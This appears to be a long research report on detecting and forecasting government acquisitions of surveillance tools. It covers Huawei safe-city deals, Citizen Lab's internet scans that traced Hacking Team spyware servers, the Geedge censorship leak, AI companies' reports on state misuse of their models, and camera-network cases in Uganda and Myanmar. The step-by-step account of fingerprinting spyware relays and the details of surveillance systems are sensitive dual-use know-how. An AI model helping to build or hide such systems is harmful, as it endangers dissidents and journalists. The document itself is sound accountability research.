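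Broader studies find that control technology follows political ties. *The Worldwide Web of Chinese and Russian Information Controls*, an Oxford working paper, concludes that Chinese methods spread more easily to countries in the Belt and Road, China's international infrastructure programme, and Russian methods to the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. These ties help in guessing which supplier a country will choose, but they are less useful for guessing when, because most have existed for years.

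The Odessa Journal reported that Positive Technologies, a Russian cybersecurity company under US sanctions, was expanding in post-Soviet states in 2025. The report relies on intelligence from Ukraine, which is at war with Russia and has reason to stress the threat. Selling network security is also different from equipping the police.

State visits are better at predicting when a deal will be announced. The Philippine contract had been in preparation for almost two years when Xi arrived in Manila, and the visit was the occasion for signing it. A current case in Egypt could test this. According to the Human Rights Foundation, Huawei has made an AI proposal there that may also involve the speech recognition company iFlytek, and Xi visited within days to discuss closer ties. So far this is only an offer. A forecaster could record it now, with deadlines of three years for a contract and five for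 a working system, and score the result later.

### Trade among authoritarian states

Many accounts of the market describe autocracies equipping one another, including Dergacheva's *How Authoritarian States Are Building an International Market for Digital Surveillance* (Global Voices, October 2026). *Digital Surveillance Is Going International* (Easy Mandarin News, 2026), a simplified version for language learners, makes four main claims, which the simplification may have sharpened.

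1. Some countries sell cameras, servers and surveillance software to Asia, Africa and Latin America.
2. They often present the systems as smart cities or crime prevention.
3. Buyers can quickly build large-scale surveillance without developing it themselves.
4. AI lets governments act before protests begin.

The evidence for both the sales and the marketing is strong. CSIS found that 37% of Huawei's safe-city agreements were in Asia and 22% in sub-Saharan Africa, and the AidData projects extend to Latin America. The buyers are too mixed a group to describe this as trade among authoritarian states, since only 27% of the agreements were in countries rated "not free", with 44% in "partly free" countries and 29% in free ones.

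Rapid adoption is much more doubtful, given what happened in the Philippines. The Insider reports that even Russia, which supplies other autocracies, had connected only about 7% of its 15 million cameras to AI by May 2026.

The claim that AI helps police stop protests in advance has the least support. The FSB ordered a system called "Spider" from Mikord, a company in Kazan, to find opposition figures in media coverage and forecast unrest. Mikord could not make it work, and the FSB's duty officers went back to writing their summaries with older tools. AI has been more useful to police after protests. Belarusian security services have searched old footage for people who marched in 2020 and 2021, and the authorities have jailed some of them years later.

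The most closed states do trade with each other. Besides the help for Ariantel, The Insider reports that FindFace, a Russian facial recognition product, has appeared in Iran, and that China supplies Russia, Iran and North Korea with servers, processors and ready-made algorithms. But the article gives no contract dates for the Iranian cases, so it is unclear whether any public tie came first. The Belarusian system runs on software from a local company, Synesis, so there was no foreign partnership to detect.

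### Mapping the spyware business

Spyware companies rarely publicize their deals, so researchers have studied their corporate structures instead. The Atlantic Council's 2024 report *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* covers 435 entities in 42 countries between 1992 and 2023.

| Type | Number | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Vendors | 49 | Make or sell spyware |
| Subsidiaries | 36 | Belong to a vendor |
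| Partners | 24 | Do business alongside a vendor |
| Suppliers | 20 | Provide parts, such as ways to break into phones |
| Holding companies | 32 | Own vendors |
| Investors | 95 | Put in money |
| Individuals | 179 | Found, run or own shares in the companies |

The original dataset draws on company registers, court records, press reports and leaks. It shows vendors concentrated in Israel, Italy and India, often with the same founders, and companies that changed names and moved between countries. *Mythical Beasts* (Graham, Roberts and Bansal, 2025) extended the dataset to 561 entities in 46 countries. It added 130 entities, of which 43 were new in 2024, and found that the number of US investors had grown from 11 to 31.

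The dataset covers sellers and their backers, but not the buyers a forecaster wants to identify. A new subsidiary or reseller could help identify likely buyers if companies opened offices where they expected to sell, but most known cases suggest that they don't.

In Mexico, Graham and colleagues identified ten companies that had resold or brokered spyware, including NSO's Pegasus. Some of their contracts appear to have disguised both the product and the original vendor. The companies had been operating since at least 2011, but none of them was in the 2024 dataset. Researchers learned about them from hacked files, documents that later Mexican governments released, and investigations of the people involved. Mexico was already notorious as a Pegasus customer by then, so in practice researchers found the resellers by starting from a known customer.

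A reseller's location can also be a poor guide to where its customers are. From 2012 the Italian company RCS Labs helped sell Hacking Team's spyware to agencies in Bangladesh, Pakistan and Turkmenistan. Hacking Team was Italian too, so the partnership alone gave no hint of these customers. The sales became public only after the Hacking Team breach.

Japan offers a cleaner test of whether a vendor's local partnership predicts a government customer. It entered the dataset because Sompo Cyber Security began a partnership with Cognyte, an Israeli surveillance company, in 2024. If a Japanese agency buys spyware from Cognyte after that date, the partnership will have predicted the sale. There is reason to doubt this will happen, since the partnership may concern other products and Japan has joined an international statement against the misuse of commercial spyware. Malaysia and Panama are also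 new to the dataset, but companies in this business move between jurisdictions to avoid scrutiny, so a registered office there may have nothing to do with local police.

Gaps in company registers also limit the method. The registers of the United Kingdom and Czechia show a firm's full history, but those of Israel, India, the United Arab Emirates, Mexico and the British Virgin Islands publish little or nothing, and a company that wants to hide is likely to register in such a place. The researchers also assumed that a company was still active in 2024 if they found no sign that it had closed, so they may have counted some closed firms as active.

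### Which sales become public

As with the Carnegie records, safe cities become known through publicity far more often than spyware does. Huawei has promoted safe cities in its annual report, on its websites and in videos, and CSIS used some of that material to compile its list. Even for safe cities, though, Huawei has more reason to publicise a signing than a cancellation.

Researchers' choices about what to study add a second bias. CSIS set out to find Huawei's agreements, and AidData's AI dataset covers only Chinese state finance. There seems to be no equally detailed list of safe-city deals by American, European or Israeli companies, though these companies also sell to repressive governments. Halim (2026), in *How European Surveillance Technology Facilitates Repression in Egypt and MENA*, argues that weak EU export controls leave the trade in European surveillance tools in the Middle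 East and North Africa largely unchecked.

Suppose 40 countries buy surveillance AI, half from Chinese companies and half from others. Researchers find an earlier memorandum or partnership in 15 of the 20 Chinese cases but in only 5 of the other 20. Chinese companies then account for 75% of the cases with a known earlier tie, but only 50% of all sales. As an early sign, vendor ties have a recall of 75% for Chinese sales and 25% for the rest. Finding no tie with a Chinese company should therefore lower a forecaster's estimate of the chance of a Chinese sale, while finding no tie with an Israeli or European vendor should hardly change the forecast for that vendor.

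## Internet scans, leaked files and AI companies' misuse reports

Israeli and European spyware companies seldom name their customers, but outsiders can sometimes trace them through the computers that relay messages, files and recordings from an infected phone or laptop to the agency that planted the spyware. The Italian company Hacking Team is the best test of this method, because researchers published a list of its suspected customers in February 2014 and the company's own files leaked 17 months later.

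### How the scans worked

Hacking Team's main product, Remote Control System, could copy files, record Skype calls and switch on a computer's webcam. The company advertised it as "untraceable". Stolen data travelled through a chain of relay servers in several countries, so anyone who examined an infected computer would not see a government address. Citizen Lab's *Mapping Hacking Team's "Untraceable" Spyware* explains how researchers traced these chains to their endpoints.

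1. They worked out what Hacking Team's servers looked like from outside. Some imitated a common type of web server imperfectly, and others presented security certificates in an unusual format.
2. They searched archived scans of the whole internet for servers that matched.
3. They grouped servers in different countries that presented identical certificates, on the theory that each group belonged to one customer.
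4. They looked for the machine to which each group passed its data. Some older computers number the packets they send in sequence, so anyone who contacts one can see how many it has sent. The researchers waited until such a machine was idle, sent a request to a suspected proxy and checked the number again. An unexplained jump meant that the proxy had passed the request on.
5. They checked whether that machine sent the data any further. If it didn't seem to, they called it an endpoint and assumed that the customer ran it.

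In one case, servers in Hong Kong, the United States, the Netherlands and Britain shared a certificate and all passed requests to a fifth server in Mexico. The researchers could trace the requests no further, so they added Mexico to the list.

An endpoint's internet address usually reveals the country and the company that provides the connection, but not the user. One Saudi endpoint was registered to a shipping company. Morocco had six endpoints, and the leak later revealed two customer agencies there. Hacking Team sold to many kinds of organisation, so an endpoint alone can't show whether the police or a foreign intelligence service is using the software. Motherboard, a technology news site, found 23 intelligence agencies, 30 law enforcement agencies and 11 "other" bodies in a client spreadsheet from May 2015.

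Even an endpoint's country may not show which government is using the software. Privacy International's *Eight things we know so far from the Hacking Team hack* reports that the US Drug Enforcement Administration ran Hacking Team's software from the American embassy in Bogotá, so an endpoint in Colombia could have belonged to an American agency. Colombia still belonged on the 2014 list, because its police intelligence directorate had also become a customer in 2013, according to AS/COA's *Hacking Team's Reach in the Americas*.

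### Matching the list with the leak

Citizen Lab named 21 governments as suspected current or former users. It had found endpoints in 18 of those countries. For Oman, Panama and the United Arab Emirates, it relied mainly on other evidence, such as an infected document about Omani poetry.

In March 2015 Hacking Team's spokesman, Eric Rabe, told Human Rights Watch (2015) by email that Citizen Lab's map was "not accurate". Four months later, hackers released the company's files. Citizen Lab (2015) reported that the files confirmed all 21 countries it had listed, and that Hacking Team's engineers had sometimes privately agreed with its findings.

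The leaked spreadsheet gives the year of each customer's first purchase, which makes it possible to match the lists country by country.

| First purchase | Named by Citizen Lab in 2014 | Not named |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 to 2009 | Hungary, Italy, Malaysia, Morocco | Singapore, Spain |
| 2010 | Mexico, Saudi Arabia | Czech Republic, Luxembourg |
| 2011 | Egypt, Oman, Panama, Turkey, United Arab Emirates, Uzbekistan | United States |
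| 2012 | Ethiopia, Kazakhstan, Nigeria, Poland, South Korea, Sudan | Russia |
| 2013 | Azerbaijan, Colombia, Thailand | Bahrain, Cyprus, Ecuador, Mongolia |
| 2014 or 2015 | None | Albania, Brazil, Chile, Denmark, Honduras, Lebanon, Romania, Switzerland, Uganda, Vietnam |

Citizen Lab was looking for current or former users, so a fair count includes all 31 countries that had bought by the end of 2013, even those whose subscriptions had lapsed. All 21 countries that Citizen Lab named were among them, so its precision was 100% and its recall was 68%. The scans alone found endpoints in 18 of the 31 countries, a recall of 58%.

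The company's renewal list marks most customers as "Active" or "Expired", but Sudan and Russia as "Not officially supported", according to Business Insider's *Hacked security company's documents show a laundry list of questionable clients*. Both had bought the software, so both belong in the count. Tunisia is not in the spreadsheet, but the Tunisian group Nawaat found that the country's government had a 45-day contract in 2010, according to the US digital rights group EFF. Adding Tunisia would lower recall to 66%.

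Journalists and campaigners published client lists of different lengths in the days after the leak, so recall can be calculated in other ways. EFF counted at least 38 governments and Privacy International at least 45. Privacy International's *Surveillance company Hacking Team exposed* names 36 and leaves out Turkey, though The Intercept (2015) found the Turkish National Police in the company's records. Engadget's *How spyware peddler Hacking Team was publicly dismantled* (2015) includes Syria, but the emails quoted by The Intercept show only that a salesman was looking for business there in 2011. Dividing 21 by 45 gives a recall of 47%, but this penalises Citizen Lab for not naming governments that had not yet bought anything.

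Citizen Lab got all 21 names right, but that doesn't prove its method never fails. A method that was right only 87% of the time would get 21 names in a row right about once in twenty tries. Even so, the result is far better evidence than trade fairs or vendor partnerships can offer. Of roughly 195 countries, 164 were not customers by the end of 2013, and Citizen Lab named none of them. If it had wrongly named one, the likelihood ratio would still have been above 100.

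Countries that Citizen Lab did not name were less likely to be Hacking Team customers. Of these roughly 174 countries, 10 were customers, or about 6%, compared with 16% of all countries. But they could still have had similar tools from elsewhere. EFF pointed out that this might well be true of China, France and Israel, which were also missing from the leaked client list.

The scans were worst at finding the newest customers. Citizen Lab named 18 of the 24 countries that had first bought before 2013, but only three of the seven that first bought in 2013. These numbers are small, but the newest customers matter most for early warning. The test for endpoints also worked only on machines that numbered their packets in sequence, so it could have missed customers with newer machines.

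### Morocco from purchase to proof

Privacy International's *Facing the Truth* reports that, according to the leaked client list, Morocco's High Council for National Defence (CSDN) first bought the software in 2009, and the country's domestic intelligence agency, the DST, first bought it in 2012. Both bought through an Emirati intermediary.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2009 | The CSDN makes its first purchase |
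| 27 May 2012 | An archived internet scan records a Moroccan endpoint, which nobody recognises at the time |
| 13 July 2012 | Someone sends the news site Mamfakinch a fake tip with a link to the spyware |
| 21 August 2012 | Slate links the attack to Hacking Team |
| 10 October 2012 | Citizen Lab publishes a technical analysis |
| February 2014 | Citizen Lab names Morocco as a suspected government user |
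| July 2015 | The leak confirms the purchases |

Slate's *Scandale (2).doc* (2012) is the earliest public evidence in this sequence. It appeared 32 to 44 months after the first purchase, depending on when in 2009 the CSDN signed, and said it was impossible to be sure that the Moroccan authorities were using the software. Citizen Lab first named the government as a suspected customer at least four years after the purchase.

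The evidence surfaced because Mamfakinch's journalists suspected an infection after opening the file and passed it to security experts. *Backdoors are Forever* (Marquis-Boire, 2012) traced the message to a Moroccan mobile internet address and identified the program as a variant of Hacking Team's. If the CSDN had used the software carefully for three years, outsiders would have had nothing to analyse.

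The DST, by contrast, bought in the same year that the evidence appeared, so the delay in its case was at most a few months. But none of the public evidence in 2012 distinguished between the two agencies, and observers could not have known that there was a new customer.

The leak revealed one possible sale in advance. Hacking Team had listed Morocco's gendarmerie as an "opportunity" for 2015 and hoped to earn €487,000 from it. Such sales forecasts would be an excellent early signal if outsiders could see them regularly. A leak this large also disrupts the deals it reveals. After this one, Hacking Team had to ask its customers to stop using the software.

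### Why the scans were late

Across the 21 countries, the median gap between the year of the first purchase and the publication of the list was three years. Italy, which first bought in 2004, had the longest gap, at ten years.

Much of this delay came from the scan data. The six countries on the list that had bought the software by 2010 all first appear as endpoints between 25 May and 16 June 2012. They can't all have installed it in those three weeks, so the dates probably show when the archived scans began to pick up such servers. A web domain connected to one of the Saudi endpoints had already matched a Hacking Team fingerprint in December 2010, the year of the first Saudi purchase.

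The archives covered 2012 and 2013, and for all nine countries on the list that first bought in those years, scans recorded an endpoint in the same calendar year or the next. Sudan's intelligence service made its second payment in September 2012, and its endpoint appeared that December. The public learned of it 14 months later, when the researchers published. Regular scanning and prompt publication could therefore have cut the delay between sale and disclosure to about a year or less, but not to zero, since a server appears only after a sale.

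The Sudanese endpoint was good evidence that Sudan had bought the software, but it did not show how well its officers could use it. In January 2014, more than a year after the endpoint appeared, a Hacking Team engineer trained the Sudanese service. According to emails The Intercept read, most of the trainees had trouble typing a username and serious difficulty moving the mouse.

Internet scans for Hacking Team's spyware found real customers, with no known false alarms, but usually years after the contract. Scans like these are therefore strong evidence that a government already has a tool, but they are of little use for predicting purchases.

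### Later tests

Research on other vendors is consistent with this, but countries where spyware is found are not always customers. In 2018 Citizen Lab listed 45 countries where it suspected that phones were infected with NSO's Pegasus. The list was based on traces of infected phones rather than customers' servers, and at least ten operators seemed to be spying across borders. Canada was on it, and an operator linked to Saudi Arabia turned out to be targeting a Saudi dissident there. Treating all 45 countries as customers would produce false alarms. In 2025, during WhatsApp's lawsuit against NSO, NSO's lawyer named Mexico, Saudi Arabia and Uzbekistan as customers, and all three were on the 2018 list.

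Internet scans can still miss customers. In March 2025 Citizen Lab traced servers of Paragon, another Israeli vendor, to suspected customers in Australia, Canada, Cyprus, Denmark, Israel and Singapore. Italy was not on the list, though its government had acknowledged a month earlier that it was a customer.

In March 2024 the security company Recorded Future published a scan that identified Angola as one of 11 countries where customers were probably using Intellexa's Predator spyware. Amnesty International reported in February 2026 that Predator had infected an Angolan journalist's phone in May 2024, about two months after the scan was published. Published scans can therefore help possible targets protect themselves, even when they come too late to stop the sale.

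In October 2025 the chief executive of Memento Labs, Hacking Team's successor, confirmed to TechCrunch that researchers had caught a government customer using the company's malware. The confirmation provided another check on the first step of the method, identifying the product. Hacking Team had refused for years to confirm any customer.

### The Geedge files

Geedge Networks, a Beijing company, sells equipment that governments install inside phone and internet companies to filter and monitor traffic. Fang Binxing, known as the father of China's Great Firewall, founded it in 2018. About 100,000 of its internal documents leaked in 2024. Journalists and human rights groups spent almost a year reading them, according to Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025), and published their findings in September 2025.

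The system can block websites, cut off whole regions, detect people who use tools to get round censorship, and locate individual users. It also uses machine learning to classify traffic, according to a summary by the anti-censorship project Lantern. These functions are closely related to surveillance AI, although many of them don't need AI.

| Customer | When Geedge's work began | Approximate delay before the leak became public |
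|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | Around 2019 | Six years |
| Ethiopia | Around 2021 | Four years |
| Pakistan | 2023 | Two years |
| Myanmar | 2023 | Two years |

Parts of this were already visible from other signals. The Canadian company Sandvine ended its contract in Pakistan in 2023 under pressure from US sanctions. Pakistan still wanted to monitor its internet traffic, so a forecaster could have expected it to look for a new supplier. Geedge took over and built on Sandvine's existing hardware. The Carnegie inventory of spyware excludes network monitoring, so it would not have recorded the new deal even if the deal had been public.

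The campaign group Justice For Myanmar named Geedge as a supplier to Myanmar's military government in mid-2024, more than a year before the main reports on the leak. According to Lantern, measurements by the OONI project from June 2024 to March 2025 showed that access to Psiphon, a tool for getting around censorship, was "highly limited" in Myanmar. These measurements are consistent with the group's claim, but they don't show who the supplier was.

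Such tests can be very incomplete. In *Geedge Cases*, Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues (2026) extracted 6.9 million web domains from the files and tested them from inside China, Pakistan, Myanmar and Algeria. Of the blocked domains they found, 298,955 (93.7%) were on neither of the two lists that researchers normally use for testing. The comparison somewhat favors the leaked files, because a list of 6.9 million domains will contain more blocked ones than a list of one million. The files also lacked many blocked sites that were on the usual lists. In Pakistan, they contained only 37% of the blocked sites from a list of the world's most popular sites.

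Sheffey and colleagues could not test connections in Kazakhstan or Ethiopia, the two customers that had used Geedge longest. The standard tests show that a government is blocking websites, but they don't reliably show whether it has bought a new system, because the number of sites blocked on the test list can stay the same after a purchase or rise without one.

The Geedge deals also show why trade records would have been a weak signal. Internet companies install the equipment in their own data centres, where it looks like other network hardware. In Myanmar, the documents point to Frontiir, a provider with investors in Denmark, Norway and Britain. Frontiir denies helping with censorship or surveillance. The Jamestown Foundation notes that foreign customers can receive new functions through software updates, and customs officers don't record these updates.

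These updates matter because Geedge was testing more intrusive functions in China. From 2022 it worked in Xinjiang on software that maps people's relationships from their online activity, raises an alert when a target changes SIM card, and looks for unusual gatherings. Kazakhstan and Ethiopia were already customers by then, so the tests came too late to predict those sales, but they could be an early sign of functions that existing customers might receive later.

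The leak has not been fully analysed. According to GFW Report's *Geedge & MESA Leak*, several teams had analysed the documents, but nobody had yet examined the source code carefully. Lantern's summary also mentions one customer country that the researchers had not identified.

The Hacking Team and Geedge leaks provided the best evidence of who the customers were, but leaks are unpredictable. Hackers released the Hacking Team files all at once, and reporters published client lists within days. A small group had the Geedge files for about a year because it had to translate and index them, so they were published well after both the sales and the leak.

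### Why AI needs a different method

Internet scans find spyware because it has to send data from a target's phone back to the agency. A language model in a police data centre can read files the police already hold, so it may never exchange data with the outside world, which would leave scans no traffic to trace.

Internet scans can find some language models, but they reveal almost nothing about who runs them. In January 2026 the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported about 175,000 servers in 130 countries that ran open models with a popular program, Ollama, and that people had left reachable from the internet. The owners could be students, companies or police officers. By contrast, finding a spyware server narrows the search to governments, because only they are supposed to buy spyware. A police force that follows basic security rules also won't appear in a scan for Ollama servers.

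The nearest replacement for scans comes from AI companies that run their models on their own computers. They can see what a user asks, when, and from which account. Some publish reports on accounts they have banned.

### What the companies have reported

In February 2025, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reported that it had banned accounts whose users were debugging code and writing sales pitches for a surveillance program that searched foreign social media for calls to protest against the Chinese government. The users claimed that the results went to Chinese authorities, including embassies, but OpenAI could not verify this. It linked the accounts to China based on the users' own descriptions, their Chinese-language prompts and their activity during mainland office hours. This is decent evidence of where the users worked, but weaker evidence that a state agency was already a customer, since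 a salesperson may exaggerate.

In October 2025 OpenAI reported on accounts that appeared to have links to Chinese government bodies. One user asked for help with a proposal for a system that would combine travel and police records to warn about Uyghurs and other people considered high-risk. Another wanted promotional material for a tool to scan social media for political, ethnic and religious content. These requests are unusually early signs, because a proposal comes before a contract and often before a tender.

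OpenAI's February 2026 report contained stronger evidence of a working operation. A user connected with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused, but the user later returned with status reports to edit, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. The status reports also described efforts to intimidate Chinese dissidents abroad. OpenAI's investigators matched some of these descriptions to real online activity, including false rumours that a dissident had died, so the evidence does not rest only on what the user typed.

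Google's security staff already track hacking groups that work for governments, so they can look at how those groups use Google's Gemini model. In January 2025 Google reported that Iranian groups were the heaviest users among them, mostly for research, coding help and writing. That November it described an attempt by APT42, a group that Google links to the intelligence arm of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, to build an assistant that would turn ordinary questions into searches of a database of personal data. Users could ask it, for example, to find the owner of a phone number, follow someone's travel or list people with something in common. Google disabled the accounts.

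This way of attributing accounts is probably more reliable, because it uses evidence from outside the conversation. It also limits what Google can find, because a database of hackers won't include a police analyst who has never hacked anyone.

Anthropic's 2026 report, which revealed the Malian platform and the Chinese briefings on dissidents, covers the widest range of security work. Some of its cases are more certain than others. The brochure in the leaked Colombian files gives the S2T case some outside support, but it cannot confirm who opened the account.

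The table compares the cases by stage and by the model that did, or would do, the surveillance.

| Case | What the user wanted from the company's model | Stage | Which model did the surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2025 | Debugging and sales pitches | Offer, possibly use | Apparently an open model, Meta's Llama |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | A proposal for a warning system | Before purchase | None known |
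| OpenAI, February 2026 | A campaign plan, then edits to status reports | Routine use | Not ChatGPT, which refused to plan the campaign |
| Google, November 2025 | Help building a tool to search personal data | Development | None known |
| Anthropic, 2026, Mali | Engineering of a national platform | Installation and use | Models on local machines |
| Anthropic, 2026, China | Daily briefings on dissidents | Routine use | Claude |

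The company's own model is known to have done the surveillance work only in the last case. In the others, people used the models to write, plan or build. Companies therefore seem most likely to notice a project during development, which is a good time for an early warning. But OpenAI did not publicly name the agencies behind the proposals it saw in 2025, so outsiders could not look for the matching tenders.

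### Accuracy without a test

No leak has yet let outsiders check these reports as Hacking Team's files let them check Citizen Lab's list. The companies publish summaries and a few examples but keep the full conversations and account records private. Readers can't calculate the reports' precision, and wording such as "likely" and "apparently" doesn't translate into a percentage. The companies have some reason to be careful, because a false accusation against a government could embarrass them, but they also have an interest in showing that they catch abusers.

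AI companies' misuse reports must miss most police forces that use AI. Each company sees only its own users and chooses which cases to publish. The banned accounts cover a handful of organisations, whereas many Chinese police bureaus announced DeepSeek installations in 2025 alone and had no need for an account with an American company. Police officers who do have accounts may ask for nothing suspicious, since their requests to summarise long documents look much like a lawyer's.

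When an agency runs a model locally, the model's developer can't see the prompts, accounts or volume of use, and can't cut the agency off. Anthropic could describe Mali's platform in detail because the consultant had built it with Claude. Once the platform was running on other models, Anthropic had no comparable way to see how many dossiers officers were producing or whom they were about.

The remaining evidence comes from people and paperwork. An agency may mention a model in a tender, as some Chinese buyers did with DeepSeek, or an officer may boast about it online. A contractor may use a commercial model to fix the code. Targets may also notice something, as Mamfakinch's journalists did, but not when a model reads messages the police have already collected, because no suspicious file arrives on their phones for a laboratory to examine.

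AI companies could make their reports more useful for early warning by publishing the month an account first became active, the stage the project had reached, and the country and type of agency. Citizen Lab published dates and partial internet addresses for its endpoints, so researchers can still measure its delays a decade later. With similar details from AI companies, researchers could compare each case with later tenders, leaks and court records to find out how often the companies were right.

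## Comparing the signals on past cases

Hacking Team's leaked files made it possible to test one signal properly, but nobody has similar files for camera networks. The best substitute is to take a country whose police acquired a camera network, put the public evidence in the order it appeared, and measure how long before the acquisition each piece came. Enough documents exist to do this for Uganda and Myanmar. Nigeria serves as a check, because similar signs appeared there but the cameras ended up idle.

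### Uganda's cameras

Huawei was working in Kampala, the Ugandan capital, years before the police had Huawei's cameras. AidData's *Chinese Government provides $800,000 grant for a Solar Street Demonstration Project* describes a 2012 project that the company carried out for the city authority. The first tie to the police in the same database is an embassy gift from August 2016, recorded in *China donated motorcycles and laptops to Ugandan Police Darpartment*.

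A series of murders then made cameras a political priority. After gunmen killed a senior police officer, Andrew Felix Kaweesi, in March 2017, President Yoweri Museveni promised to install them, according to Jjunju. Museveni opened the first monitoring centre, in the Natete district, on 9 October 2018, according to New Vision's *Museveni commissions CCTV cameras*. On that day 122 of a planned 150 cameras were live.

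The funding became public at about the same time. PML Daily's *Museveni commissions national CCTV camera command centre in Natete* (2018) reported that the cabinet had recently approved borrowing about $104 million. Daily Monitor's *CCTV cameras finally arrive*, probably from mid-2018, reported that the police had received the first 900 of 5,552 cameras from Huawei.

The table compares each signal with two events, the opening of the Natete centre and a police statement in November 2020. In that statement, which Quartz reported at the time, police said they were using the cameras to find people who had joined protests over the arrest of the opposition candidate Bobi Wine.

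| Signal | Became public | Lead time to the first live cameras | Lead time to use against protesters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's solar street project | 2012 | About 6 years | About 8 years |
| Chinese gift to the police | August 2016 | 25 months | 51 months |
| Museveni's promise of cameras | March 2017 | 19 months | 44 months |
| First cameras delivered | Probably mid-2018 | A few months at most | More than 2 years |
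| Loan approval reported | October 2018 | None | 25 months |
| Opposition leaders warn of misuse | August 2019 | None | 15 months |

The two earliest signals were the least useful. Nobody in 2012 could have inferred face-matching cameras from solar street lights, and an embassy that gives motorcycles to one police force gives similar gifts to others that never buy anything. Museveni's promise was the first useful signal, because he named the product and the reason for buying it.

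A forecaster who watched only Chinese banks would have missed the loan. Feldstein listed Uganda among the countries where Chinese sellers had offered soft loans, but the cabinet approved borrowing for the cameras from the local arm of Standard Chartered, a British bank. Forecasters could not have used the contract as a warning because the government kept its details secret. The date of purchase is therefore unknown, and the date of installation is disputed. Privacy International's *Huawei infiltration in Uganda* dates the start of installation to July 2019, nine months after Museveni opened the Natete centre. The later date may refer to the national network. If forecasters were trying to predict that network, the loan would have given them nine months' warning instead of none.

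People who expected to be targets best predicted how police would use the cameras. In August 2019 an opposition leader, Ingrid Turinawe, called the project a tool "to track us, hunt us and persecute us" (BusinessLIVE, *Ugandan police say CCTV system will cut crime, but citizens are sceptical*, 2019). Procurement documents could not have supplied that forecast, because they would list the same cameras whether police planned to catch murderers or track opponents.

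Uganda later turned to a different supplier. Human Rights Watch's *Uganda rights concerns over license plate tracking* (2023) describes a plan to fit every vehicle in the country with a tracking device, under a contract with a Russian company. A forecaster who followed only Huawei because of the first case would have missed this contract.

### Myanmar's two safe cities

Two cities in Myanmar planned networks of facial recognition cameras under the same elected government but chose suppliers in different ways. Myanmar Now's *Hundreds of Huawei CCTV cameras with facial recognition go live in Naypyitaw* reported that the capital switched on 335 cameras in December 2020. Twelve companies had bid, and two local ones won. In Mandalay, the second-largest city, the regional government chose Huawei first and held a competition later.

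| City | Signal | Became public | Next event | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naypyidaw | Chinese gift to the Home Affairs Ministry | January 2019 | Switch-on, 14 December 2020 | Almost 23 months |
| Naypyidaw | Tender | 2019, month disputed | Switch-on | 12 to 21 months |
| Naypyidaw | Budget request | Around the new year of 2020 | Switch-on | About 11 months |
| Mandalay | Huawei project announced | March 2019 | Contract, November 2020 | 20 months |
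| Mandalay | Call for rival offers | 15 May 2020 | Contract | 6 months |
| Mandalay | Report that the contract was signed | December 2020 | Equipment arrives, February 2021 | 2 months |

The gift, which AidData's *Embassy of China in Myanmar donates emergency police equipment* values at about $268,000, is as weak a signal as the Ugandan one. The budget request was a much better signal. The Irrawaddy, a Myanmar news outlet, quoted a member of parliament who said the council that runs the capital wanted 4.1 billion kyats ($2.7 million) for cameras in the 2019–20 budget. The installers had until September, but the cameras were switched on in December, so the official timetable was off by about three months, compared with more than ten in Hong Kong.

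The date of the tender is less certain. *Who buys and controls the CCTV?* (2022), by the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 working with Myanmar's Digital Rights Collective, reports that the council announced and awarded it in March 2019. But one of the eventual winners told The Irrawaddy that it had submitted its proposal on 16 December and was still waiting for an answer. The budget year and exchange rate in that article both point to December 2019. If so, the award came in 2020, and about a year passed between the proposals and the switch-on.

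Searching award notices for Huawei would not have revealed its role in Naypyidaw, because it supplied most of the equipment but was not the winning bidder. Huawei declined to comment to Myanmar Now for that reason. It also said that the facial recognition software was not its own, according to Human Rights Watch's *Myanmar facial recognition system threatens rights* (2021). ARTICLE 19 found one of the local winners, Naung Yoe, in the earlier Hacking Team leak. The company had asked in 2014, on behalf of the defence ministry, about a system to intercept mobile phones. This was a clue to whom the company worked for, but only someone who already suspected it would have looked.

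Customs data would have been useless because the cameras were such a small part of the budget. The Irrawaddy gives the market price of a camera as $34 to $68, so 335 of them would cost at most about $23,000, less than 1% of the budget. Cameras with facial recognition cost more, but even at $500 each the total would be under $170,000. Most of the money presumably went on cables, software and the control centre.

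Mandalay announced its partnership with Huawei at a general business trade fair in March 2019. The partnership had begun earlier, since Mandalay police officers had visited Huawei in China in 2018 and 2019. Thurein Lin reported in state media that May that the region expected to sign in June. The Irrawaddy found in the summer that nobody had signed and that the national government was reviewing the project. In October 2019, Radio Free Asia's *Myanmar Sticks With Huawei For Telecoms Buildout Despite China Concerns* nonetheless reported that the region had signed a deal earlier in the year. The region signed the contract thirteen months after that report.

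Outsiders could see some of the causes of the delay. The transport and communications ministry objected that the region had picked Huawei without a tender, and critics worried about Chinese spying. In May 2020 the government held a "Swiss challenge", a procedure in which it publishes an unsolicited offer and invites others to match or beat it. Huawei won. The region had promised a working system within six months of signing, but as late as July 2022 ARTICLE 19 could find no update on the installation.

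Myanmar's army seized power on 1 February 2021, seven weeks after the capital's cameras went live, and took over the control centres. By 18 March activists were saying that police and soldiers were using the cameras to track protests, though Thomson Reuters Foundation (2021) could not reach the authorities for comment. The army took over the Mandalay project in May. In Mawlamyine, a smaller city, the new rulers ordered contractors to speed up work on a camera network planned under the elected government, according to Burma News International's *24% of CCTV installation in Mawlamyine completed*.

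Purchasing signals could not have predicted that a junta would be running Myanmar's systems. The elected government had taken most of the steps in public, and a forecaster who watched only dictatorships would have ignored the country in 2019. But under that government, Special Branch police had already used ordinary camera footage against activists in court. How a police force uses its existing cameras may therefore predict future abuse better than the type of government that buys new ones.

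### Nigeria's idle network

Nigeria showed nearly every early sign a forecaster could want. AllAfrica reported in 2025 that a delegation led by the finance minister had signed a memorandum with the Chinese company ZTE in Beijing in 2010. A $470 million contract followed on 7 August 2010. AidData's *China Eximbank provides $399.5 preferential buyer's credit* records that the bank lent $399.5 million, or 85% of the cost, that December. The loan came four months after the contract, compared with two and a half years for Safe Philippines. Nigeria drew the full loan, and ZTE put up about 2,000 solar-powered cameras in Lagos and the capital, Abuja, along with a national radio network for the police.

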